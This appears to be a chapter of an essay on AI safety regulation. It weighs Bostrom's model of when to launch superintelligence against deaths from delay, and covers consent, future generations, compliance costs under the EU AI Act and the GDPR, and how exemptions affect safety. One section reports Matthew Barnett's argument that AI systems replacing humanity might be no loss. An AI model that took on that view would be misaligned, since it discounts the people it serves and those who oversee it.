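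### Who loses from waiting

The best delay differs from person to person. An American woman in her mid-eighties has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying within a year. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, she has an 80 percent chance of surviving a launch today. If the launch is a year away, she has a 90 percent chance of living to see it. To keep her overall chance at 80 percent, the later launch must be 89 percent safe, because 90 percent of 89 percent is about 80 percent. Safety research would therefore have to reduce the risk by almost 9 percentage points in a single year, which is a large reduction.

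A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying within the year, so a fall of 0.06 percentage points is enough for her. In general, another year's delay helps a person only if it cuts the risk by more than their yearly chance of dying multiplied by the chance that the later launch is safe. (Using the chance that a launch is safe today gives a quick approximation, which is 8 points for the older woman.)

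This rule ignores the value of the year spent waiting. When the prize is 1,400 years of life, that year is worth only about 0.07 percentage points of risk, which makes almost no difference to the older woman. But it is more than the 0.06-point reduction in risk that the 20-year-old needs. She would gain slightly from a year's delay even if the risk did not fall at all, because she gets another year of life before the gamble and is very unlikely to die during that year.

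Bostrom's formula for the best delay shows how much people's interests can differ. The best delay in years is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)], or zero if that is negative, where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which it falls, *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch and *n* is the yearly death rate after a safe launch. The table applies the formula to three people when the risk falls by a tenth each year. It keeps each person's death rate constant, so it somewhat overstates the longer delays.

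| Person's yearly chance of dying | Best delay if the risk is 20% | Best delay if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (mid-eighties) | None | 4 months |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's average) | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% (about 60) | 8.6 years | 17.3 years |

If the risk is 20 percent, a law that delays the launch by eight years is close to ideal for the 60-year-old but disastrous for the woman in her eighties, who would probably die before the delay ended. Neither is mistaken about the danger, but they disagree about the delay because she has fewer years left to live, and no launch date will suit them both.

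Bostrom's use of an average person is also misleading. He spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years that people have left on average, so 2.5 percent of them die each year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would be about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. Most people actually die in old age, and the true death rate is about 0.76 percent a year. With that rate in the formula, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The delay should be a little shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. But if the aim is to maximise the total years that existing people live, the basic model supports a much longer delay than Bostrom's table suggests.

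Bostrom expects the sick and the poor to want an earlier launch as well. The sick have less time left, while the poor tend to die sooner, have less to lose because their lives are worse, and have more to gain from abundance. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that this narrows the gap in remaining years between them and rich countries without closing it. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, has a further reason to hurry. Bostrom adds that the people who control the decision may be neither very old nor very sick. They might postpone the launch for decades in their own interest, and a new group might do the same when that date arrives.

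The argument about the poor assumes that they would receive the new medicine. Bostrom leaves aside most questions about how the benefits of superintelligence would be shared. But someone who can't get the treatment gains no years from a safe launch, and loses all her remaining years if the launch goes wrong. Unless she benefits in some other way, any risk leaves her worse off. A government that justified speed by citing the interests of the poor would need a plan for getting the medicine to them.

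The young could object that the old have already had full lives. If a launch in 2030 killed everyone, a child of ten might lose 70 years, and the woman in her eighties perhaps six. Bostrom rejects the view that years beyond about 70 add little to a life. He thinks old age seems less valuable mainly because it often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives highly, but it doesn't settle whether their chance of another thousand years should count for more than a child's chance of reaching 70.

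### How much medicine would have to improve

The 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. When readers questioned the 1,400 in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, launching it beats never launching it only if the risk is below 33 percent. If it adds five years, the limit is 11 percent, and if it adds one year, 2.4 percent. Many people who think AI will improve medicine expect gains closer to these smaller ones.

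Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would make longer delays worthwhile. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now. One reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The criticism seems fair, because specialised AI might help to produce the breakthrough. A law could restrict the most powerful general systems but let researchers use AI to design drugs, so delaying superintelligence need not delay all the medicine that AI could provide.

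Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But treatments designed by a superintelligence would presumably need some testing and distribution too, and his model assumes that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Some of the people who die during a year's delay would have died anyway, before the cure reached them. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day is therefore an upper limit on the deaths a delay could cause through lost cures.

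### Life expectancy and consent

In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the risk of universal death could instead be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader objected with an example in which a launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, as in Bostrom's calculation, but almost everyone would be appalled.

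Bostrom replied that he meant the calculation to show only that life expectancy would go up, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as reluctance to gamble. He also thinks that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected results are the same. A bargain that kills most people to benefit a few also produces extreme inequality, whereas in the original gamble everyone lives or everyone dies.

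These are real differences, but the objection doesn't depend on the 97 percent figure. Most people would also refuse to kill 5 percent of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest, although the average gain would be enormous. So a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. The reader added that the original gamble is worse in one way, because it could kill everyone, whereas a surviving 3 percent could have children and rebuild.

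One moral advantage of the gamble is that everyone faces it together and could in principle agree to it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not discussing whether they have. Surgeons need a patient's consent even for an operation that would lengthen her life. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to prove it, but Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

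Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that the patient should decide about the surgery, but somebody can still work out the odds to help her choose. Häggström doubts that people will read the paper that way. He calls Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions while others act on them. Häggström is criticizing how Bostrom presents the calculation, which could still be correct.

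Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not ask for everyone's consent, which he accepts would amount to a ban. A majority could therefore still risk the lives of a minority, or make a dying man wait for a cure. The dying man has not consented to the delay and his neighbours have not consented to the launch, so consent alone can't decide between them. But a developer that launches without asking has the agreement of neither a majority nor the people who would bear most of the risk, and the dying man's willingness to risk his own life doesn't give the developer permission to risk other people's lives.

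### The weight of future generations

Counting future generations changes the answer far more than any adjustment to the medical assumptions. Bostrom (2003) calculated that if future lives count as much as present ones, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so 10 million years is less than a hundredth of the time that civilisation might have. On this view, the deaths caused by a delay of a few decades are tragic, but they are very few compared with the lives that extinction would prevent.

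Bostrom anticipated the 2026 argument in the same paper. He observed that someone who cares only about people who exist now, or will exist anyway, has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive. Such a person should put much more emphasis on speed. The two papers reach different conclusions because they count different people. Bostrom does not claim that counting only existing people is correct, but suggests that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

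People may prefer a longer delay even if they give future generations far less than full weight. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19. Every delay in Bostrom's original table would then be at least four years.

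The researcher Matthew Barnett, who opposes delay, thinks that future generations are a weaker reason for caution than they appear. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave an empty planet, but AI systems that killed or replaced humanity might build a civilisation whose members could live lives as valuable as ours. Barnett argues that preferring a human future without evidence that it would contain more wellbeing is a prejudice in favour of our own species. On this view, human extinction would still be terrible for everyone it killed, but the case for delay depends mainly on the interests of people alive now, who stand to gain a great deal from faster medical progress. Barnett thinks that acceleration is the sensible choice for them if the risk of extinction is below about 15 percent, though he accepts that delay would be reasonable if the risk were very high.

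He also fears that governments could enforce a pause only through surveillance and control of the economy, and he doubts that they would use the extra time well. He estimates that delaying medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to about a billion premature deaths. That looks too high, because about 620 million people die from all causes in a decade, at 170,000 a day, and AI would not have saved all of them.

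Nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious, or whether they would care about anything that people find valuable. Critics of Barnett's view say this uncertainty is a reason not to hand them the future, and Barnett replies that an AI future could equally turn out better than ours. But the uncertainty does not strengthen his case enough. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be as valuable as a human one or to be worth nothing. Replacing humanity would then destroy half the expected value of the future instead of all of it, and removing a percentage point of risk would justify a delay of 5 million years instead of 10 million.

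His stronger objection is to the arithmetic. If possible future people can outnumber the living by trillions to one, the interests of everyone alive today count for almost nothing, and any sacrifice by them seems justified. Few people believe that, but most seem to want humanity to continue, and many parents would give up some of their own years for their children. If they would give up even a tenth of their years, the case for launching within months mostly disappears.

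### Whether withholding a cure is a harm

Suppose a law delays an AI system by five years, and a man dies of a cancer that the system would have learned to cure. Supporters of the law might say that the cancer killed him and the law only failed to save him. His family would have a claim against a factory that caused the cancer by polluting his water, but nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found the cure.

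The man's family could reply that the law did more than fail to help, because it forcibly stopped people who were willing to keep working, whereas the scientist chose to stop. If a gunman prevents a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, most people would say that the gunman harmed the patient, even though the disease caused the death.

The comparison with the gunman is partly convincing, but the gunman has no good reason to stop the surgeon. Suppose the operation would release a dangerous infection into the rest of the hospital, and a manager locks the operating theatre. The patient still dies, but the manager has not wronged him, because the patient had no right to an operation that endangered everyone else. If the manager was wrong about the infection, or could have made the theatre safe in an hour but took a week, the family has a serious complaint.

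A safety law resembles the locked theatre if the danger is real and the delay is no longer than necessary. The man's death still counts against the law, and a government that ignored it because cancer killed him would be deciding badly. His family may also deserve help, as the driver does under Nozick's principle of compensation. But the prospect of his death doesn't give him or the developer a right to expose other people to a catastrophe, and the government doesn't have to be certain that the law will save more lives than it loses before acting.

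### Evidence from drug approval

Drug regulation offers decades of experience with compulsory testing before release. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe before selling them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year to about 16, with little sign that the drugs still reaching patients were more effective. He put the net loss to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs.

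Later economists thought Peltzman had blamed the law for too much of the decline in new drugs, which had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain is a fair guide to what would have happened anyway, American regulation still cut research productivity by about half.

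The right amount of testing also depends on the disease. American regulators have traditionally accepted about a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does nothing. In a 2019 paper, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They found that regulators should accept a 24 to 28 percent chance for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, but only 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly. A single standard is therefore too strict for some patients and too lax for others, much as a single launch date does not suit people of all ages.

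Looser standards also do harm, because they let more useless drugs through. If companies tested 1,000 useless drugs for pancreatic cancer, about 25 would pass at the usual threshold and about 250 at the looser one. Companies might test more doubtful drugs once approval became easier, and patients and insurers would have to pay for treatments that did nothing.

Drugs and AI differ most in who bears the risk. A drug mainly endangers the people who take it (though the babies harmed by thalidomide had no choice), and companies can test it on a few hundred volunteers first. Pancreatic cancer patients can reasonably ask to try a drug that regulators would not approve for a headache. They could ask the same for an AI model that chooses cancer treatments, if the worst it could do was choose badly. But if the model could also help someone build a biological weapon, the patients could not accept that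 risk on behalf of everyone else.

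## Where the costs of compliance end up

Deaths caused by delay are the gravest harm a safety law could do, but the most common harm is financial, and the company that pays for compliance may pass the cost on to others. The money for an Illinois audit could come from the developer's profits, its staff's pay, or higher prices for customers such as the translation agency in Lisbon. Economists use "incidence" to mean who ends up bearing a cost, as distinct from who is legally required to pay it. If the developer never charges the agency more, the agency's owner has lost nothing and has little reason to complain.

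### Costs that grow with every sale

Some safety measures, such as running a second AI system that checks every answer before the user sees it, add a small cost each time somebody uses a model. In a competitive market, the split of that cost between buyers and sellers depends on how readily each side would buy or sell less. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers cut their output when what they receive falls by 1 percent. The buyers' share of the cost is the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the two elasticities.

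Suppose developers charge $10 to translate a million words, and checking the answers adds $0.60. If the elasticity of supply is 2 and the elasticity of demand is 1, buyers bear two-thirds of the added cost. The price rises to $10.40, and sellers keep $9.80 after paying for the check. Buyers face a price 4 percent higher and buy 4 percent less. Sellers receive 2 percent less and, with an elasticity of 2, also offer 4 percent less, so supply still matches demand. Any other split would leave sellers offering more or less than buyers want. The split is the same whoever is legally responsible for the check. If buyers had to arrange it themselves, they would pay $9.80 for the model and $0.60 for the check, again $10.40 in total.

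If customers could easily go back to human translators, or switch to a developer outside the law, the elasticity of demand might be 4. Buyers would then bear only a third of the cost, and the price would rise to $10.20. So a developer will absorb most of the cost if it alone has to run the check, but can pass on much more if its competitors have to run it too. This complicates the prisoner's dilemma argument for binding every developer at once, because customers pay a larger share of the cost when the law covers more developers.

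Only a few companies sell the strongest models, so the competitive formula is a rough guide. In a textbook case with straight-line demand and a constant production cost per unit, a single seller passes on half of an added cost per unit, and three competing sellers pass on three-quarters. The share approaches 100% as more sellers join.

### Costs that come before the first sale

The developer's owners pay for an annual audit at first, because the audit gives the developer no new reason to raise its price. The audit costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a million. If the developer could earn more by charging $21 for a subscription instead of $20, it would be charging $21 already, and the audit reduces its profit by the same amount at either price.

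A fixed compliance cost is a much heavier burden for a small firm than for a large one. A bill of €400,000 is 20 percent of turnover for a firm that sells €2 million a year, and 0.02 percent for one that sells €2 billion. If both normally keep a tenth of their turnover as profit, the large firm's profit falls from €200 million to €199.6 million, while the small firm's profit of €200,000 becomes a loss of €200,000. Unless the law gives it some relief, the small firm will probably close or stop selling the product.

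Prices may rise after firms leave the market. Suppose five identical firms sell a product whose price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 40 to make. If each firm chooses the most profitable output given what the others sell, each sells 10 units at a price of 50 and makes a profit of 100. A safety rule then adds a fixed cost, and firms leave until those remaining can cover it.

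| Fixed cost per firm | Firms remaining | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 130 | 4 | 52 | 14 |
| 200 | 3 | 55 | 25 |

When the rule costs 90, the owners bear all of it and customers are unaffected. When it costs 200, two of the five firms go out of business and customers pay 10 percent more. The three remaining firms earn less than they did without the rule, but more than they would under the cheaper rule that kept all five in business. A large company that supports a costly safety law may sincerely want safety, but it may also expect to be among the firms that survive.

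The duties in California, New York and Illinois impose mostly fixed costs, and the heaviest fall on companies that are unlikely to shut down over an audit. The agency owner's prices may therefore not rise at all, and the extra $10 a year assumed earlier is probably too high. The cost of the Illinois audits is not yet known, because developers don't have to commission them until 2028. But even if audits, reports and the staff to handle them cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a developer just over California's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

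Delay could easily cost more than paperwork. If a model would bring in $500 million a year, holding it back for a month postpones about $42 million of revenue, although customers who keep paying for the older model offset some of that. Over time, high fixed costs could also lead a developer to release fewer models, which would hurt customers even if prices stayed the same.

### Two figures for the EU's AI Act

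People who argue about the EU's AI Act often quote two estimates: that compliance adds as much as 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, and that it can cost a small company €400,000. Both date from 2021, when the Act was still a draft. They cover systems the Act treats as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, and most AI products are outside that category.

The 17 percent comes from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, conducted with two consultancies for the European Commission. DataGuidance, a service that tracks regulation, reported the figure in April 2021 as a share of total investment in AI. That description is easy to misread, because companies that make no high-risk AI would not face these costs.

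Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller added that a typical small or mid-sized firm that deploys a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

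Mueller's report attributed this figure to the EU's own impact assessment. In a reply that September, CEPS (2021) said its study had instead estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products). Maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year. The top of that range plus a year's maintenance is €401,400, which is presumably where the €400,000 came from.

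CEPS objected that a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system already, and that compliance costs less for later products. It also pointed out that only providers of high-risk AI need such a system. Under the Act, a company that develops and sells a hiring tool is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. The press release therefore attributed the cost to the wrong firms. The agency owner in Lisbon, who rents a model to translate brochures, would not owe it, because the agency is not a provider and translating brochures is not a high-risk use.

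The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system, so including the cost would be misleading. That is a fair assumption about a manufacturer of medical devices, but a start-up with ten employees and a new hiring tool may well not have one. A first-year cost of €400,000 is believable for that start-up, but it is a poor guide to what a typical company would pay.

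Mueller acknowledged that the €31 billion estimate depends mostly on how many systems count as high-risk. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the report had overestimated that number and that its cost estimates were largely overstated. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) criticised both Mueller's analysis and the Commission's, and asked the Commission to explain parts of its own in more detail.

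Later papers omit most of these qualifications. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, write that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 or, "put differently", add 17 percent to development costs. The two figures are not equivalent. They would match only for a system that cost about €2.35 million to develop, and most of the €400,000 pays for procedures that a company sets up once and can use for everything it makes. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, still quote both figures, citing a different later paper for each.

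Yew and colleagues argue more convincingly that high costs may lead firms to rearrange their products to fall outside the Act. Few firms will openly break it, because its fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. But a company might have an employee sign off on each of its system's recommendations and then argue that the system doesn't act autonomously. The company would save the cost of compliance, and the people assessed by the system would lose the Act's protection without getting anything in return.

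Industry groups have since produced higher estimates. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which presents the case of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, gives an initial cost of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers whose product counts as high-risk, followed by up to €150,000 a year. That would be €6,400 to €12,000 per worker initially and up to €3,000 per worker each year after. These figures come from a lobby group, but fixed costs hurt small companies like this one most.

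Complying also takes time. *Making digital regulation work*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that an organisation needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single technical standard, and counts about 35 standards planned for the Act. Standards bodies expected to finish most of them by early 2026, and the original deadline for high-risk systems was August of that year. A company could have missed that deadline by waiting for the final text, but starting earlier meant it risked having to redo the work.

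### What Europe's privacy law cost

All of those figures are forecasts. The closest comparison with measured costs is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies anywhere that sell to people in the EU. They must keep records of how they handle personal data, report breaches and in many cases appoint a data protection officer. The AI laws require a similar kind of work, but the GDPR covers far more firms, including many small ones.

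Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 patent-holding companies outside the EU from 2011 to 2020. They calculated the share of each industry's output that went to European consumers before the GDPR, then checked whether companies in the more exposed industries did worse after 2018 than the others. Profits fell by 2.1 percent among the technology companies most exposed to the law, but their sales did not change measurably. Across all the companies, the law had no significant effect on profits or sales.

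The technology companies' ordinary operating expenses hardly changed, but their exceptional expenses rose by about 23 percent and their wage bills by about 11 percent. By 2019 the fall in profits was no longer detectable. This roughly fits a law that mostly imposed a one-off cost that owners had to absorb. Prices could still have risen while sales revenue held steady, however, because a company that charges 1 percent more and sells 1 percent less takes in about the same amount.

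Some of the cost did reach customers. Companies outside Europe that relied on technology from EU suppliers saw their profits fall by about 2.2 percent, which Frey and Presidente take as a sign that the suppliers passed on their costs. Much like the agency owner in Lisbon, these customers paid part of the cost when a legislature they couldn't vote for regulated their suppliers.

Smaller companies seem to have suffered more. When Frey and Presidente sorted companies by number of employees, the effect on small ones was about 2 percentage points larger. When they sorted by assets, only small companies had a significant loss. Sorting by sales showed no difference, and the data include too few small companies to support a firm conclusion.

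Frey and Presidente's *The GDPR effect*, an earlier version of this research, reported much larger losses, with profits down 8 percent and sales down 2 percent among companies that sold to the EU. According to their VoxEU summary, *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, that version covered 61 countries and every sector, while the published article covers 31 countries and fewer industries. The published article's 2.1 percent is the better guide to AI rules, but Frey and Presidente stop short of saying that the GDPR caused that loss. It may be partly due to something else, such as Brexit, which hit many of the same exporters, though they tried to allow for changes in European demand.

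*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the EU's privacy law took effect, the European firms were storing 26 percent less data and doing 15 percent less computing than the comparison suggests they would have without it. The paper estimates that data would have had to become 22 percent more expensive on average, and 28 percent more expensive for software firms, to cause cuts that large.

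The effect on total costs was far smaller. Data make up less than a quarter of what firms spend on data and computing, and most firms spend much more on other things, such as staff. Demirer and colleagues calculate that production costs rose by about 0.6 percent for software firms, 0.2 percent for services and 0.1 percent for manufacturers. Across all the EU firms in those industries, these increases add up to €18.1 billion a year. Larger firms again had smaller increases.

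The two studies are more consistent than their numbers make them look. If a software company spends $80 for every $100 of revenue, a 0.6 percent rise in its costs reduces its profit by 2.4 percent unless it can raise its prices. But the 0.6 percent covers only costs that vary with production, whereas the accounts that Frey and Presidente used also include one-off costs, such as new computer systems. Demirer and colleagues cite survey estimates of the cost of compliance: $1.7 million for small and mid-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The large businesses paid about 40 times as much, but many of them must be hundreds of times as big.

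Johnson's 2023 review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that most studies, though not all, report harm to firms. Researchers have trouble finding companies unaffected by the law to compare against. Johnson also found some improvements in privacy. The figures above don't include those improvements, so we can't tell from them whether a customer who paid more was worse off overall.

Abiri, who doubts that regulation slows innovation much, cites research on environmental rules that led companies to invent cheaper or better processes and so recover some or all of their compliance costs. The GDPR may have prompted similar invention, since technology companies filed more patents related to data protection after the law. But companies that depended on European technology spent more on research while their profits fell. New inventions may eventually repay these companies, but they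 had not done so in the period that Frey and Presidente studied.

### When one firm's duty becomes another firm's saving

Most AI products involve at least two companies, a developer that trains a general model and a firm that adapts it for some purpose, such as answering patients' questions. A safety rule for one changes what the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can make the final product less safe.

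In the model, the developer first chooses how safe and how capable to make the system. The adapting firm then improves it further and sells it, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest example, rescaled here to avoid decimals, each point of safety or capability brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the developer and the firm split equally. Raising either by *x* points costs *x*²/100, so each extra point costs more than the last.

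Without a rule, each company adds 25 points of safety, so the product ends up with 50. Each company stops at 25 because a 26th point would cost it slightly more than the 0.5 it would receive. Both would earn more if each added 50 points, but neither can trust the other to do so, because each pays the whole cost of its own work and gets only half the revenue.

Now suppose the law requires the adapting firm's product, which already has 50 points of safety, to have at least 40. If the developer does no safety work, the adapting firm must supply all 40 points itself or leave the market. The developer then receives 20, half the revenue from safety, without spending anything. That is more than the 18.75 it would keep by carrying on as before, when it would receive 25 and spend 6.25. The developer therefore stops its safety work, and the product's safety falls from 50 points to 40.

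The table extends the example to other rules. The profits include what each company makes from improving the system's capability, which is the same in every row.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by adapting firm | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Adapting firm must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 38.8 | 22.8 |
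| Adapting firm must reach 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 48.8 | 12.8 |
| Developer must reach 40 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 35.3 | 45.0 |
| Developer must reach 50, adapting firm 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 43.8 | 43.8 |

A rule that requires 60 points from the adapting firm makes the product safer, but that firm pays for all of the improvement and for the work the developer has stopped doing. Its profit falls by about two-thirds, while the developer's rises. When the rule applies only to the developer, the adapting firm still adds its usual 25 points, and in the model such a rule never backfires.

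The last row is the most favourable case for regulation. Safety doubles and both companies earn more, because each can now count on the other to do its part. The two companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as Alder and Birch, except that they are partners instead of rivals. Even with lower standards of 30 for the developer and 60 for the adapting firm, both earn slightly more than they would without a rule.

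Laufer and colleagues prove that, in games with costs of this form, at least one weak rule will backfire whenever both companies would have invested in safety and capability without a rule. This happens even if the companies negotiate their shares of the revenue after learning the rule. Joint gains also occur in a wide range of these games, though possibly not where work on capability already makes safety much cheaper.

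Tsoy reaches a different conclusion with a model in which one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. A minimum safety standard for the agencies changes nothing if they already meet it. A stricter standard increases the total amount of safety work, and the developer does at least as much of it as before.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on their shares before either has done any work, so the developer can do less without being paid a smaller share. In Tsoy's, the developer does its safety work first and negotiates its fee afterwards. A travel agency that must meet a strict standard will pay more for a model that is already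 close to it, so a developer that has done less safety work has to accept a lower fee.

Real contracts fall in between. A hospital group with a large budget can test several models and bargain over the price. The agency owner in Lisbon pays the price on the developer's website and has little idea how much safety work went into the model. Backfiring seems more likely where most customers are like her, unless enough of them can compare models and switch.

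Even in Tsoy's model, strict rules reduce the companies' profits, and if the rules are strict enough, the agencies may give up the chatbot or the developer may leave the market. The form of the fee also affects who pays. A fee for each use works like the $0.60 check, since it raises the cost of serving every customer and leads the agencies to sell less. A flat subscription does not affect how much they sell, and it gives the developer more reason to invest in safety. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and both models assume that regulators can reliably tell whether a product meets the standard.

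The American state laws put their duties on the developer, and neither model shows that rules on developers reduce safety. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both developers and the firms that build on their models, but its detailed rules for high-risk products fall on the provider, which may be a small firm that has built a hiring tool on another company's AI model. If those rules are weak and the developer's duties don't cover the same risks, the small firm could take over safety work that the developer used to do, and probably do it less well.

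### Paying with a slower or weaker product

Customers can also lose out when compliance delays a product or limits what it does, even if its price stays the same. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and let invited users try it. It opened the chatbot to the general public only on August 31, more than five months later, after China's new rules for generative AI had come into force and regulators had approved it. Baidu may have needed some of that time anyway, and the Chinese rules restrict political content as well as dangerous content, so the whole delay should not be attributed to safety requirements.

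Moonshot, another Chinese company, accepted a loss of quality in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Criminals lose some help as a result, as do the security specialists whom companies hire to break into their systems and find weak points.

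Anthropic took another approach with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Most users would rarely notice, but because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly catch harmless ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and the filter diverts 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It would divert 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the people who got the weaker model would have asked for nothing dangerous.

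The people whose requests trigger a safety filter are unlikely to be a random sample of users. A virologist will trigger it far more often than a translator. If the filter sends a tenth of her requests to a model that is half as useful to her, she loses 5 percent of her subscription's value while paying the same as everyone else, which is like a small price rise only for people in certain jobs.

Of these three companies, only Baidu was waiting for a government's permission. Moonshot and Anthropic chose their own limits, so the resulting losses are not costs of mandatory safety requirements, although a law that demanded similar limits would impose similar losses. A voluntary limit can also become a legal duty if a large developer writes such a filter into its Californian safety framework. The biologist gets the same weaker answers either way, but the legal duty leaves the developer less free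 to make an exception for her.

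## Who is exempted, and what exemptions do to safety

A law that made safety filters compulsory could exempt the virologist if her university vouched for her. A start-up might also ask for an exemption because it can't afford an audit, and party E, who places no value on the protection, might ask not to pay for it. Granting these requests would have very different effects on safety, though politicians tend to discuss them all as relief from red tape.

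### Little risk, little money or little benefit

Exempting someone who poses little risk barely reduces safety. A company that trains a small model to sort invoices can't contribute to an epidemic, so auditing it for catastrophic risk would waste money. But it is hard to tell who is harmless without running the test the exemption was meant to avoid.

Someone who can't afford the test may be as dangerous as someone who can. If a ten-person company trains a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen, the company's lack of money doesn't make the model less dangerous. The people who want the test could pay for it instead, as they could for the hobbyist.

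E asks for an exemption because E gains nothing. E is an honest holdout with a good case, but nobody can check E's claim, and other parties can copy it. Suppose the five parties share the bill of 100 equally and then exempt E. The other four now owe 25 each. D, whose protection is worth 5, claims it is worth nothing and gets an exemption too. A, B and C now owe 33.3 each, which is more than the 30 that C's protection is worth. C would have gained 10 under the original rule but now does better by making the same claim. That leaves A and B owing 50 each. B only breaks even, and if B also drops out, A won't pay 100 for something worth 60. The rule then collapses, although it was worth 145 in total, more than the bill of 100.

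Some exemptions of this kind survive. American law exempts the Amish from Social Security taxes if they object to insurance on religious grounds, but they must also give up the benefits, so few other people have a reason to pretend. That condition wouldn't work for E, who can't give up protection from an epidemic. Countries with conscription have instead made conscientious objectors do civilian work in place of military service. A legislature could likewise let E pay 20 towards flood defences instead of AI audits. Nobody would then save money by lying, though E would still be worse off unless E wanted the flood defences.

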